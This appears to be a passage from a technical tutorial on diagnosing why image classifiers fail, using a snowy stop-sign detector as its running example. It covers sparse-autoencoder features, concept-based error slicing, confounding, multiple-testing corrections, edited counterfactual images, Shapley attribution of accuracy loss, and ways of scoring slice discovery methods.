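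Fresh images that match a description, such as those Gao and colleagues retrieved, give a better estimate of how severe a failure is within its group. But retrieved snowy signs may still be harder or easier to detect than the snowy signs on a particular road. To learn how much the failure matters on that road, the engineer also needs to count how many photographs show snow in a random sample from the detector's own cameras.

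## Reading candidate factors from the model's internal features

Slicing, captioning and searching all look for what the images a model gets wrong have in common, but they don't show what went wrong inside the model. A stop-sign detector that fails on snowy photographs may have learned to treat snow as evidence that there is no sign, or the snow may simply hide the sign. An engineer can try to tell these two explanations apart by testing which of the features the network computes from an image affect its answer. Those features then become candidate factors.

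### Rewriting activations as a few features

Activations are the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a list of activations for each patch at each layer. A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network, to rewrite each list using a few features from a large dictionary.

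Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this for CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 24,576 features. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the offsets b. The list f(x) contains the strength of each feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training minimises

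‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f(x))

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature, so most strengths end up at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared this sparsity rule with two others. TopK keeps only the k strongest features, while a gated autoencoder uses one set of weights to choose the active features and another to set their strengths. The choice of rule made little difference to how well a classifier could use the features.

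Nobody has to list the features beforehand. A person can find out what a feature responds to by looking at the image patches that activate it most. Stevens and colleagues found a feature for crashes in CLIP, which responded to damaged cars, plane crashes and cartoons of accidents.

The dictionary may still leave out things that the model represents. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2's embeddings and on the features of an autoencoder trained on ImageNet. The features gave slightly higher accuracy than the embeddings on ImageNet (83.8% against 83.2%) and clearly higher accuracy on a set of difficult photographs (61.8% against 58.2%), but lower accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions (66.3% against 75.2%). For a ResNet, the features did worse than the embeddings on every test set. The drop on renditions may be because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs,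 so training on it did little to make the autoencoder keep information about artistic style.

### Switching a feature off

To test a feature's role, Stevens and colleagues change its strength and run the rest of the network. They first record the reconstruction error, x − x̂, and add it back after the change. If feature k has direction d_k and the new strength is zero, the edited activations are

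x′ = x − f_k(x) d_k

The edit removes only one feature's contribution and keeps everything else, including what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Changing features that responded to bird markings changed the predicted species as expected.

Switching off a feature changes the network but not the scene. Suppose the detector is right on 60% of snowy photographs, and on 75% once an engineer switches off a feature that responds to snow. Some of the failures then came from how the detector used that feature, perhaps as evidence against a sign. In the remaining failures, snow may cover the sign, and switching off a feature can't make the sign visible. If covered signs caused all the failures, switching off the snow feature would fix none of them, even though snow caused them all. The test is therefore better at revealing spurious correlations than factors that hide or distort the object.

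### Scoring concepts by their gradients

When a dictionary has thousands of features, researchers need a way to shortlist candidates. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller dictionary and ranks its entries by how they would have to change to correct the model's mistakes. The method requires images with class labels but no labels for the suspected bias.

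1. For each class, take the images that the model assigns to it, cut them into patches and compute the activations.
2. Factorise the activations into about ten concepts whose directions and strengths can't be negative. A concept can then only add evidence, never subtract it.
3. Take the class's false negatives (members that the model missed) and false positives (images that it wrongly assigned to the class). For each, move the activations a step in the direction that most reduces the loss. The model's weights stay the same.
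4. Compare which concepts are active before and after the step.

The bias score of a concept is

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

where E_FN is the increase in the share of false negatives on which the concept is active, and E_FP is the decrease in that share among false positives.

Consider a classifier that uses water to recognise waterbirds. When it misses a waterbird on land, the image shows the bird but no water, so the step should add a water concept. When it mistakes a landbird at sea for a waterbird, the step should remove that concept. Suppose the step raises the share of missed waterbirds with an active water concept from 10% to 75%, and lowers the share of mistaken landbirds with one from 80% to 25%. The concept's score is the average of the two changes, ½ (0.65 + 0.55) = 0.60. Vitry and colleagues flag any concept that scores above 0.55.

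The reasoning assumes that false negatives already show the real features of their class. If reeds hide most of the bird, the step may add bird features instead, and the score would then count legitimate evidence as a bias.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets with known biases, in which background, gender or colour matched the label for 95% of the training images. They removed the flagged concepts from the activations and measured accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

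| Dataset | Worst group, original model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond or other hair | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits (three audit sets) | 31.2% | 15.0–30.4% | 4.6–19.1% |

The results are clearest for the birds, where an automatic labelling program described the main concepts with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. On the portraits, the flagged concepts correlated only weakly with gender (0.16, against 0.12 for the other concepts). They seemed to show hair length, lips and eye make-up, which is plausible because a small patch of a face can't show gender as a whole. On the digits, removing the concepts did not help, possibly because colour and shape were mixed in the same directions.

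The method also produced false alarms and misses. At the working threshold of 0.55, it flagged an average of one or two concepts per unbiased digit model, and removing them lowered accuracy on the worst group from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set. According to the paper, the method does not falsely report biases in unbiased models, where no concept scored above 0.7. In ten runs, it never flagged the grey associated with the digit nine. The method works best when the model makes many mistakes, so it is less suited to auditing a detector that is right 95% of the time.

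### Features trained to separate kinds of failure

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns features that reconstruct the activations well, whether or not they relate to errors. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) train one to help predict failures of CLIP and similar models. They sort CLIP's answers into four categories: correct, wrong on an ordinary image, wrong on a corrupted image, and wrong on an image altered by an attacker. The corruptions are speckle noise, blur, spatter and increased colour saturation.

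Training has three stages. The first trains the autoencoder in the usual way, with 49,152 features. The second freezes it and trains a small network to predict the category from the 300 strongest features in each image. The third trains both together on the sum of their losses, so that the features change to make failures easier to predict.

On ImageNet, the method chose the right category for 73.0% of images. On the simpler task of telling correct answers from wrong ones, its AUC was 0.814, compared with 0.776 for the best competing method. The method's AUC fell to 0.702 without the third stage, and a predictor trained on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.646. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, the method's AUC was 0.939.

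Ma and colleagues then examined the 1,000 most frequently active features. When CLIP was right, 703 were class-specific and 297 were ambiguous or related to style. On ordinary errors, the split was 586 to 414. The two kinds of artificial failure showed smaller shifts in the same direction.

This describes what happens inside CLIP when it fails, but not what caused the failure. If CLIP can't recognise a triumphal arch, we would expect fewer arch features to be active. The failure categories were also fixed in advance, so the predictor would have to put a failure caused by snow into one of them.

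The third stage may even make factors harder to find. Ma and colleagues measure how class-specific a feature is by the entropy of the classes among the ten images that activate it most, with lower entropy meaning more class-specific. A feature for snow could have top images from ten different classes, which would give the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits. The third stage lowered the average entropy from 2.60 to 1.96 bits. This helps predict errors, but someone looking for snow or blur would want to look among the high-entropy features, which Ma and colleagues describe as ambiguous, related to style or noisy.

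### Models that predict concepts first

An engineer can build a model whose features have names from the start, instead of interpreting the features after training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, such as "red" and "octagonal", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE, a method by Konforti and colleagues, looks for error slices in such a model.

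The first step selects the concepts that matter most for the model's mistakes. If the model gives concept i a probability of c, the score for changing that concept is

T = (1 − c) × KL(y0 || y) + c × KL(y1 || y)

where y is the model's original prediction, y0 and y1 are its predictions after someone sets the concept to absent or present, and KL is the same measure of difference between distributions that appears in a VAE's training. The method averages T over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten concepts with the highest averages.

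The tested models converted each concept to a yes or no before predicting the label. Suppose the detector gives "octagonal" a probability of 0.3, so the model treats it as absent and predicts a stop sign with 20% probability. If setting the concept to present raises that probability to 90%, KL(y1 || y) is about 1.15. KL(y0 || y) is zero because the concept already counts as absent, so T is 0.3 × 1.15, or about 0.34. If the detector had given "octagonal" a probability of only 0.01, T would be about 0.01, although correcting the concept would help just as much. The score can therefore be low for concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

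The second step groups the misclassified images by their concept predictions, using a mixture model as Domino does. It favours groups whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. The third step explains each group by changing one concept at a time and measuring how much an image's probability of belonging to the group changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords. These keywords show what defines the group, which may differ from what caused its errors.

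Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known error slices. For each known slice, they took the best-matching discovered slice and counted how many of its ten most probable images belonged to the known slice. The table gives the average shares for models whose two parts were trained together.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.83 | 0.62 (Domino) |
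| Portraits classified by sex | 0.84 | 0.64 (Domino) |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.91 | 0.86 (Domino) |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.50 (HiBug2) |

These are good results, but the comparison probably overstates CB-SLICE's advantage. CB-SLICE formed 8 to 15 slices on these datasets, whereas the rule for choosing the number of slices gave Domino only 4 to 7, far fewer than the 25 its designers used. Having more slices increases the chance that one of them will match. CB-SLICE also uses only misclassified images, so its slices can't show how often the model fails on the group they come from.

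### Correct concepts and wrong labels

Konforti and colleagues' experiments show that a concept bottleneck model can make systematic errors even when its concept predictions are correct. This contradicts the premise of their method, CB-SLICE, that "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions". In the digit task, the model predicts the sum of two digits. When both digits were 1, 90% of the training images were red. On pairs of 1s that were not red, the model recognised both digits correctly but always gave the wrong sum. The error came from the final layer, which had seen this combination of concepts only 25 times. The model failed in the same way on a rare pair of 2s.

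The method did find these slices, and the researchers consider the distinction useful. The model needs to recognise the concepts better if the keywords are wrong, but probably needs more examples of the combination if they are all correct. The premise is therefore too strong, though the method can still be informative when the premise doesn't hold.

An incomplete list of concepts is harder to work around. Suppose "snow" isn't on the list, and snow makes the detector miss the concept "red". CB-SLICE might then report that the model fails when it doesn't recognise red. That would be true, but it might lead an engineer to collect photographs of faded signs instead of snowy scenes. In the experiments, the list always included the planted cause. For example, the researchers added four kinds of background to the bird concepts and "red" to the digit concepts. They acknowledge that the method needs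 complete and accurate concept labels, so it has the same main limitation as a list written in advance.

The method also can't be applied directly to an ordinary detector. An engineer can train a concept model for the same task, but it may fail differently. The plain network was right on 75.0% of waterbirds on land, while the two concept models were right on 47.7% and 63.6%. For cats outdoors, the plain network was right on 68.0% and the concept models on 56.0% and 38.0%. A slice found in the concept model may therefore reveal a problem that is much smaller in the original network. Konforti and colleagues point out that a concept model can also be built on top of an existing network, which might reduce the difference.

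### Different seeds, different features

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for a list of concepts, but the features they learn may depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language-model activations, changing only the seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with the penalty on feature strengths. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

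A factor such as snow doesn't depend on a random seed, so a feature that appears in one dictionary but not in another trained with a different seed may reflect the training run more than a real factor.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial reply. They found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has little effect by itself. Groups of unstable features also covered much the same directions in every run, but each run divided those directions up differently, like the two codes for sign size and brightness. (The impossibility theorem concerns independent factors and doesn't directly apply to sparse features.)

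The small average effect of unstable features is less reassuring for someone looking for rare failures. A snow feature that is active on 3% of photographs contributes little to an average over all of them, even if it determines the detector's output on every snowy one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mostly respond to rare things, so a small average effect isn't a good reason to ignore them.

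Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested vision models directly. Li paired each sampled feature with the feature in another seed's dictionary that had the closest direction, switched off each one separately, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from switching off the sampled feature.

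| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs, so the matches are not accidental. But the share that passed depended heavily on the setting. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, the share was also about 41%, which suggests that smaller dictionaries may be more stable. Each autoencoder learned from only 4,000 images, and larger collections might give different results.

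Li also checked whether several features in the second dictionary could together match one in the first. Using a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to 345 of 2,560 in the least stable setting. So unstable features usually aren't features that the second dictionary has simply split into several.

An engineer could train several dictionaries and keep only the features that have the same effect in all of them. This would remove accidents of training, but a stable feature could still mix two factors that usually occur together, such as snow and dusk. It is also unclear whether a stable feature keeps the same meaning to a person. Li tried to check whether the features that passed kept their names across seeds, but too few features had names in the available annotations to tell.

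### Relying on a feature and failing because of it

A stable, well-understood feature may have a large effect on the model without being a weakness. For example, a stop-sign detector should rely on a feature for red octagons. Switching that feature off might lower accuracy from 95% to 50%, a larger drop than for any other feature, but this would only show that the detector uses the right evidence. Ranking features by their effect would therefore put legitimate ones near the top.

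Even relying on an illegitimate feature can be harmless while the spurious correlation behind it still holds. Vitry and colleagues saw a version of this with the coloured digits, where their evidence was weaker when the test images shared the model's bias, because few of those images broke the link between colour and digit.

All three methods use errors in some way to choose the features, which helps, but a feature can be common among errors without causing them. Switching the feature off shows whether the model's answers depend on it. To learn whether snow itself makes the detector fail, the engineer still needs photographs of the same sign with different amounts of snow.

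## Confirming that a factor causes the failure

The stop-sign detector is right on 60% of the snowy test photographs and 96.1% of the others. To find out whether snow causes the extra errors, an engineer has to compare snowy and snow-free photographs that are otherwise alike. Most of the snowy photographs were taken at dusk, so light is the obvious property to hold constant.

### Snow and clear weather in the same light

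Suppose someone has recorded the light in every photograph.

| Photographs | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, dusk | 200 | 45% |
| Snow, day | 100 | 90% |
| No snow, dusk | 500 | 45% |
| No snow, day | 9,200 | 98.9% |

At dusk, snow makes no difference. By day, it costs about 9 points. To combine these into one figure, the engineer gives both groups the light of the whole test set, which is 7% dusk and 93% day:

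with snow: 0.07 × 45% + 0.93 × 90% = 86.9%

without snow: 0.07 × 45% + 0.93 × 98.9% = 95.1%

The difference for snow is about 8 points, compared with 36 in the raw figures. The raw difference was larger because two thirds of the snowy photographs were taken at dusk, but only 5% of the others were. The same calculation for dusk, weighted to 3% snow and 97% no snow, gives 0.03 × 45 + 0.97 × 53.9, or about 54 points. Dusk is therefore the main weakness, and snow is a smaller one.

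In the notation of interventions, the engineer has estimated

E[loss | do(snow)] = sum over l of P(light = l) × E[loss | snow, light = l]

This equation holds if light is the only confounder and snow doesn't change whether it is dusk. The engineer shouldn't hold constant anything that snow causes. For example, snow brightens a scene, so comparing only equally bright photographs would remove part of snow's effect.

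The estimate of 8 points is uncertain by about 6 points either way because it depends on just 100 photographs of snow by day. If all 300 snowy photographs had been taken at dusk, the data couldn't have shown the effect of snow by day.

### When nobody recorded the light

Without a record of the light, the engineer knows only that the detector got 180 of 300 snowy photographs right and 9,320 of the 9,700 others. These totals fit the table above. They also fit a detector that is unaffected by snow and is right on 45% of dusk photographs and 98% of daylight ones, if 215 of the snowy photographs and 351 of the others show dusk. A third possibility is that light has no effect and snow lowers accuracy by the full 36 points. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because all three explanations give the same totals.

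Light is visible in a photograph, so someone could label it later, but only if they suspected that it mattered. Other confounders, such as a faulty camera, may be hard to see. An experiment avoids this problem because adding snow to an existing photograph doesn't change the time of day or the camera, whether or not anyone recorded them.

### Checks in order of effort

It makes sense to start with the easier checks, since many candidates will fail them.

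1. Collect fresh images that fit the description, including those the model gets right, and measure accuracy on all of them. In the user study of slice discovery tools, many of the participants' descriptions failed a test of this kind.
2. Compare these images with others that lack the factor but match them in light, location and whatever else someone has recorded.
3. Edit images to make pairs that differ only in the factor.
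4. Check the result on real photographs in which the factor changes and little else does.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a similar sequence for text classifiers. It first searches for text patterns associated with a particular label, then tests those associations again on held-out data. A language model then removes the pattern from individual examples while preserving their meaning, and a second language model checks the edit. The method treats a pattern as one the classifier uses only if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label.

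The last step matters because a correlation in the data doesn't show what a model has learned from it. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two classifiers on the same data and tested which of ten patterns each relied on. One relied on nine and the other on six. An engineer who replaces a detector therefore has to repeat the edits, even if the new detector was trained on the same photographs.

### The worst of many slices

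Fresh images are necessary partly because the worst of many slices can look bad by chance. Take the earlier case of 100 slices of 100 images, with a true error rate of 5% in each, and suppose that one slice has 12 errors instead of the expected five. For a slice chosen in advance, the probability of 12 or more errors is only 0.43%. But the probability that at least one of 100 independent slices has that many is

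1 − (1 − 0.0043)^100 ≈ 35%

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false report at 5%, each slice needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) below 0.05%, which here requires at least 14 errors. This strict rule can miss real weaknesses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to q, which the engineer chooses. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and reports the first k findings. With m = 100 and q = 10%, a single slice with 12 errors would not be reported, because its p-value of 0.43% is above the 0.1% threshold for k = 1. Five such slices would all be reported, because the threshold for k = 5 is 0.5%.

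Slices often overlap, which makes their tests dependent, and the procedure's guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier performs unusually, uses the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It also searches for subgroups in one part of the data and tests them on the other, comparing each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance.

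If a method uses the model's errors to form the slices, as Domino does, the slices' error rates are inflated, and correction alone isn't enough to fix this. The engineer should settle on a rule such as "shows snow", then apply it to new images without looking at the model's answers.

Suppose the engineer collects 100 new images for the slice with 12 errors and confirms it as a weakness if the detector gets at least ten of them wrong. This check would wrongly confirm an ordinary slice 2.8% of the time. It would confirm a slice whose true error rate is 12% only 77% of the time, so it would miss almost a quarter of such weaknesses.

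Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured both kinds of mistake in audits of a language model. Their method, JANUS, shuffles the labels that mark which examples have a property to estimate how large a gap can arise by chance. It then requires a gap of at least ten points on held-out examples. When they shuffled the errors on a benchmark with 41 candidate properties, so that no pattern was real, JANUS still selected at least one pattern in 23.0% of runs. The held-out check reduced this to 8.5%. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gave fewer false reports, with 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it.

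JANUS also missed most real patterns in small samples. In simulations with the same sample size of 115 examples, it confirmed a true 15-point gap only 3.8% of the time, and the gap had to be about 46 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. A model may therefore still have serious weaknesses even if an audit this small confirms none.

Held-out data protects against chance but not against confounding. If most of the new snowy photographs were also taken at dusk, the 36-point gap will appear again. Repantis and colleagues also caution that passing their checks doesn't establish causality.

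### Changing one thing in a photograph

An edited pair lets the engineer compare the detector's answers on the same scene with and without snow. Suppose the engineer adds snow to 1,000 photographs, and the detector's answer changes from right to wrong on 90 of them and from wrong to right on 10. Accuracy falls by (90 − 10)/1,000, or 8 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 2 points.

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *LANCE*, using photographs from 15 ImageNet classes. A program captions each photograph, a language model changes one concept in the caption, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. The change can affect the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image, such as a painting instead of a photograph. As a control, the researchers also passed the photographs through the generator without changing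 their captions.

| Model | Original | Regenerated without an edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

Changes to the background affected the models' confidence most, followed by changes to the type of image. In one example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same sled pulled by schnauzers.

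The control shows that regenerating an image does little harm by itself, but it can't measure damage from the edits. Fifteen people looked at a sample of 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95%. If the labelled object was missing from the other 5%, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have recognised it in about 80% of those images, accuracy would fall by 4 points, compared with the measured drop of 5.8. The sample is too small to determine how much of the drop came from bad edits, but they could account for much of it.

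### What else an edit changes

Some of the edits also changed people in ways nobody had requested. When the generator was told to turn a woman into a lifeguard, it also changed her apparent gender, and when it was told to turn people into athletes, it changed their apparent race. It had probably learned these associations from its training images. An editor trained mostly on images of snow at dusk could also darken a scene when it adds snow, and the engineer would then blame the snow for failures caused by the darkness.

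*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) measured such side effects in chest X-rays. The editor had to add fluid around the lungs, while a separate classifier scored 14 other findings from 0 to 1. Drift was the average absolute change in a finding's score during the edit. The median drift was 0.46 for an unconstrained editor and 0.20 for one that had to limit changes to the other findings. Both made steady progress towards the requested change. Drift was larger for findings that tend to occur alongside fluid in the data.

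These figures depend on the classifier, which may confuse findings that often occur together. The same classifier also guided the constrained editor, so the editor's improvement may come partly from satisfying that classifier. Two radiology trainees, who ordered the images by severity, provide some independent support. Their order agreed better with the intended order when the editor was constrained (a rank correlation of 0.61, against 0.47 without the constraints).

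Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, so an editing model told to remove the collapsed lung may remove the drain too. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses two masks to prevent this, one for the area to edit and one for the area to keep. It applies the instruction only inside the edit mask and restores the keep area at every step. The area outside both masks can change slightly, so that no visible border appears.

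A classifier still reported a collapsed lung when the image no longer showed one but still showed the drain. This is much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on drains than the earlier finding that similar classifiers did worse on patients without drains. The researchers also found that a COVID-19 classifier relied on the markers that hospitals put on X-rays. But masks work only if the factors mostly occupy different parts of the image, as a lung and a marker do, so they can't separate snow from dusk, which both affect the whole scene.

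Several checks can catch a bad edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which an editor processes an image without being asked to change its content. In some examples, a program that looks for differences still flagged objects such as a curtain or a window. The engineer can also run the detector on these control images. If it loses 2 points on them and 8 points on images with added snow, the snow accounts for about 6 points, assuming that both edits leave similar artefacts. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) regenerates the original images with the same generator, so both sides of the comparison have similar artefacts.

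For a local edit, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and little outside it. The region must not come from the editor's own mask because, as *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) explains, an editor that can't alter anything outside its mask will always get a perfect score for the area outside it.

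A change in pixels doesn't show whether the scene still means the same thing, so *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a model to answer roughly five yes-or-no questions about facts that should have changed and facts that should not have. For the stop sign, the questions could include whether there is snow, whether the sign is still readable and whether it is still daytime.

Balakrishnan and colleagues had human annotators label their synthetic faces, then used the labels to adjust for unintended differences that remained between matched faces. They generally avoided labeling with a classifier because its biases could distort the result.

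Real photographs are still needed to show that the model's weakness isn't limited to edited images. For example, a fixed camera could photograph the same signs at noon on snowy and clear days. In earlier comparisons, Leclerc and colleagues found good agreement between renderings and photographs, but most of the confusions that Wiles and colleagues found in generated images never appeared in their search results. Prabhu and colleagues report that other diagnostic datasets support some of their findings, such as a reliance on background colour when recognising howler monkeys, but the finding about dog breeds and sleds has no such support.

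### Dividing a loss of accuracy among causes

When a detector moves to a new town, several factors may change together. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the resulting loss in performance among the causal mechanisms that changed. It builds on *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021), which explains a change in the data by replacing old mechanisms with new ones. A large change in the data may not affect a particular model, so the 2023 paper measures the change in the model's performance instead.

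Let C be the set of mechanisms that may have changed. For any subset S, Val(S) is the change in performance when only the mechanisms in S take their new form. The share of mechanism d is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players:

Attr(d) = (1/|C|) × sum over S without d of [ Val(S and d) − Val(S) ] / binom(|C| − 1, |S|)

Here |C| is the number of mechanisms, and binom(|C| − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S that leave out d. The formula averages the effect of changing d over every order in which the mechanisms could change. The order matters because the effect of one change can depend on which mechanisms have already changed.

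Suppose 30% of the photographs in the new town are taken at dusk instead of 7%, and half of the photographs in each kind of light show snow. The accuracy for each combination of snow and light is the same as in the first table.

| Mechanisms in their new form | Accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0 |
| Light | 82.6% | −12.4 |
| Snow, given the light | 91.0% | −4.0 |
| Both | 79.6% | −15.4 |

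If the light changes first, the detector loses 12.4 points, then another 3.0 when the snow changes. If the snow changes first, it loses 4.0 points, then another 11.4 when the light changes. Averaging the two orders attributes 11.9 points to light and 3.5 to snow, which add up to the total loss of 15.4. A factor whose mechanism hasn't changed is assigned zero loss, even if the detector is very sensitive to it.

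The method estimates the model's accuracy in the imaginary town, where only the light has changed, by reweighting the old photographs, so no new ones are needed. Each dusk photograph counts 0.30/0.07 = 4.3 times and each daylight one 0.70/0.93 = 0.75 times. For more complicated data, the researchers train classifiers to tell old examples from new ones and calculate the weights from the classifiers' outputs. Reweighting works only if everything that occurs in the new town also occurred in the old one.

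The researchers changed one to six mechanisms in a test on generated faces with a known causal graph. On average, 72% to 100% of the mechanisms with the largest shares were ones they had changed, depending on how many they changed.

They also applied the method to Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals for tumour detection. When a model trained at one hospital was used at another, the method attributed most of the performance loss to a change in the images, P(X), and little to a change in how labels depend on images, P(Y | X). This is useful for choosing a repair, but the analysis treated the whole image as one variable, so it can't show whether the staining, the scanner or something else caused the loss.

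The division also depends on knowing the causal graph. For Camelyon17, the researchers assumed that the image determines the label, because pathologists assign labels by looking at images. In a simple example, they show that reversing the graph should move all of the loss from the feature to the label. In a simulation where only the dependence of the label on the feature had changed, the method assigned no loss to the feature's own distribution when it used the correct graph, but it assigned loss to both mechanisms when it used the reversed graph. The method also assumes that every variable in the graph has been recorded, so it can't solve the problem of the missing light.

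### Harmless apart, harmful together

Suppose the detector is right on 95% of photographs with low sun, 95% with a dirty windscreen and 95% with neither, but only 55% with both. The interaction is the accuracy with both, minus the accuracy with each one alone, plus the accuracy with neither:

55 − 95 − 95 + 95 = −40 points

If a model fails only when low sun and a dirty windscreen occur together, adding low sun to photographs taken through a clean windscreen will not reduce accuracy, and neither will adding dirt to photographs without low sun. If each factor independently affects 10% of the test photographs, accuracy is 91% with low sun and 95% without it. The 4-point gap is real but barely indicates the 40-point drop in photographs with both factors.

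To find an interaction between two changes, the engineer needs four versions of a scene: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated five-by-five grids of faces for this purpose, with hair length varying in one direction and skin tone in the other.

Shapley values can hide an interaction because they split its effect between the factors. If the detector moves from a place where low sun and dirty windscreens are both very rare to one where both are constant, each factor gets about 20 of the 40 points lost. Yet cleaning the windscreen would recover all 40. The engineer should look at the values for the separate subsets of factors as well as the final shares.

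Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. With the same number of separate images divided equally among the four groups, the margin of error for the interaction is twice as large as for the average effect of one factor. There are also more interactions to test. Sixteen factors form 120 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.04% for each pair.

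## Judging whether a discovery method found what was there

An engineer who has confirmed that dusk and snow harm the stop-sign detector still doesn't know how many other factors do. Recall, the share of existing weaknesses that a method finds, is the obvious score for a discovery method, but nobody can compute it for a real model because the total number of weaknesses is unknown. Plumb and colleagues point out that counting them would require listing every coherent subset of the images and checking the model on each one. With just 16 yes-or-no properties, a subset can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives 3^16, or about 43 million, subsets. A weakness may also depend on a property that isn't among those 16.

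False alarms are just as hard to count, because a slice that matches no known weakness may be a mistake or a new discovery. *HiBug2* reports finding no standardized way to evaluate slice discovery methods. Instead, researchers usually cause some failures on purpose and check whether a method finds them.

### Planting a failure

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases this way to evaluate Domino: 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. For each case, they took data with detailed labels and altered the training set in one of three ways.

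- For a rare slice, they made one subclass only 1–10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they selected images so that the label and some other property had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice consists of the images where the two disagree.
- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to 1–30% of the images in one subclass.

They then trained a model on the altered data and counted the case as valid if the model was more than 10 points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere.

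A trained model can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore made a second set of cases with simulated models. For photographs, a simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it, and its other errors are random. Methods often score higher on these cases, partly because the answer key is more complete and partly because the planted gap is larger than in many trained models.

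### Scoring the top ten images

The usual score is precision at k, with k = 10. This is the fraction of the ten images most likely to belong to a discovered slice that also belong to a given planted slice. Each planted slice gets the score of its best-matching discovered slice, and the final score is the average over the planted slices.

Suppose a tester has planted two failures in the stop-sign detector, snow and glare. Of the top ten images in slice A, seven show snow and two show glare. Of the top ten in slice B, two show snow and five show glare. Snow scores 0.7 from slice A, glare scores 0.5 from slice B, and the average is 0.6.

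Eyuboglu and colleagues report that, by their own measure of success, Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. Domino missed most of the planted slices, even though each had a simple name and a large effect.

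Taking the best match favours methods that return many slices. If glare appears in 10% of the images, a slice of ten random images will score 0.1 on average, but the best of five such slices will score about 0.22 and the best of 25 about 0.32. The score also ignores every slice that isn't a best match, so a method can return one good slice and 24 meaningless ones without lowering its score.

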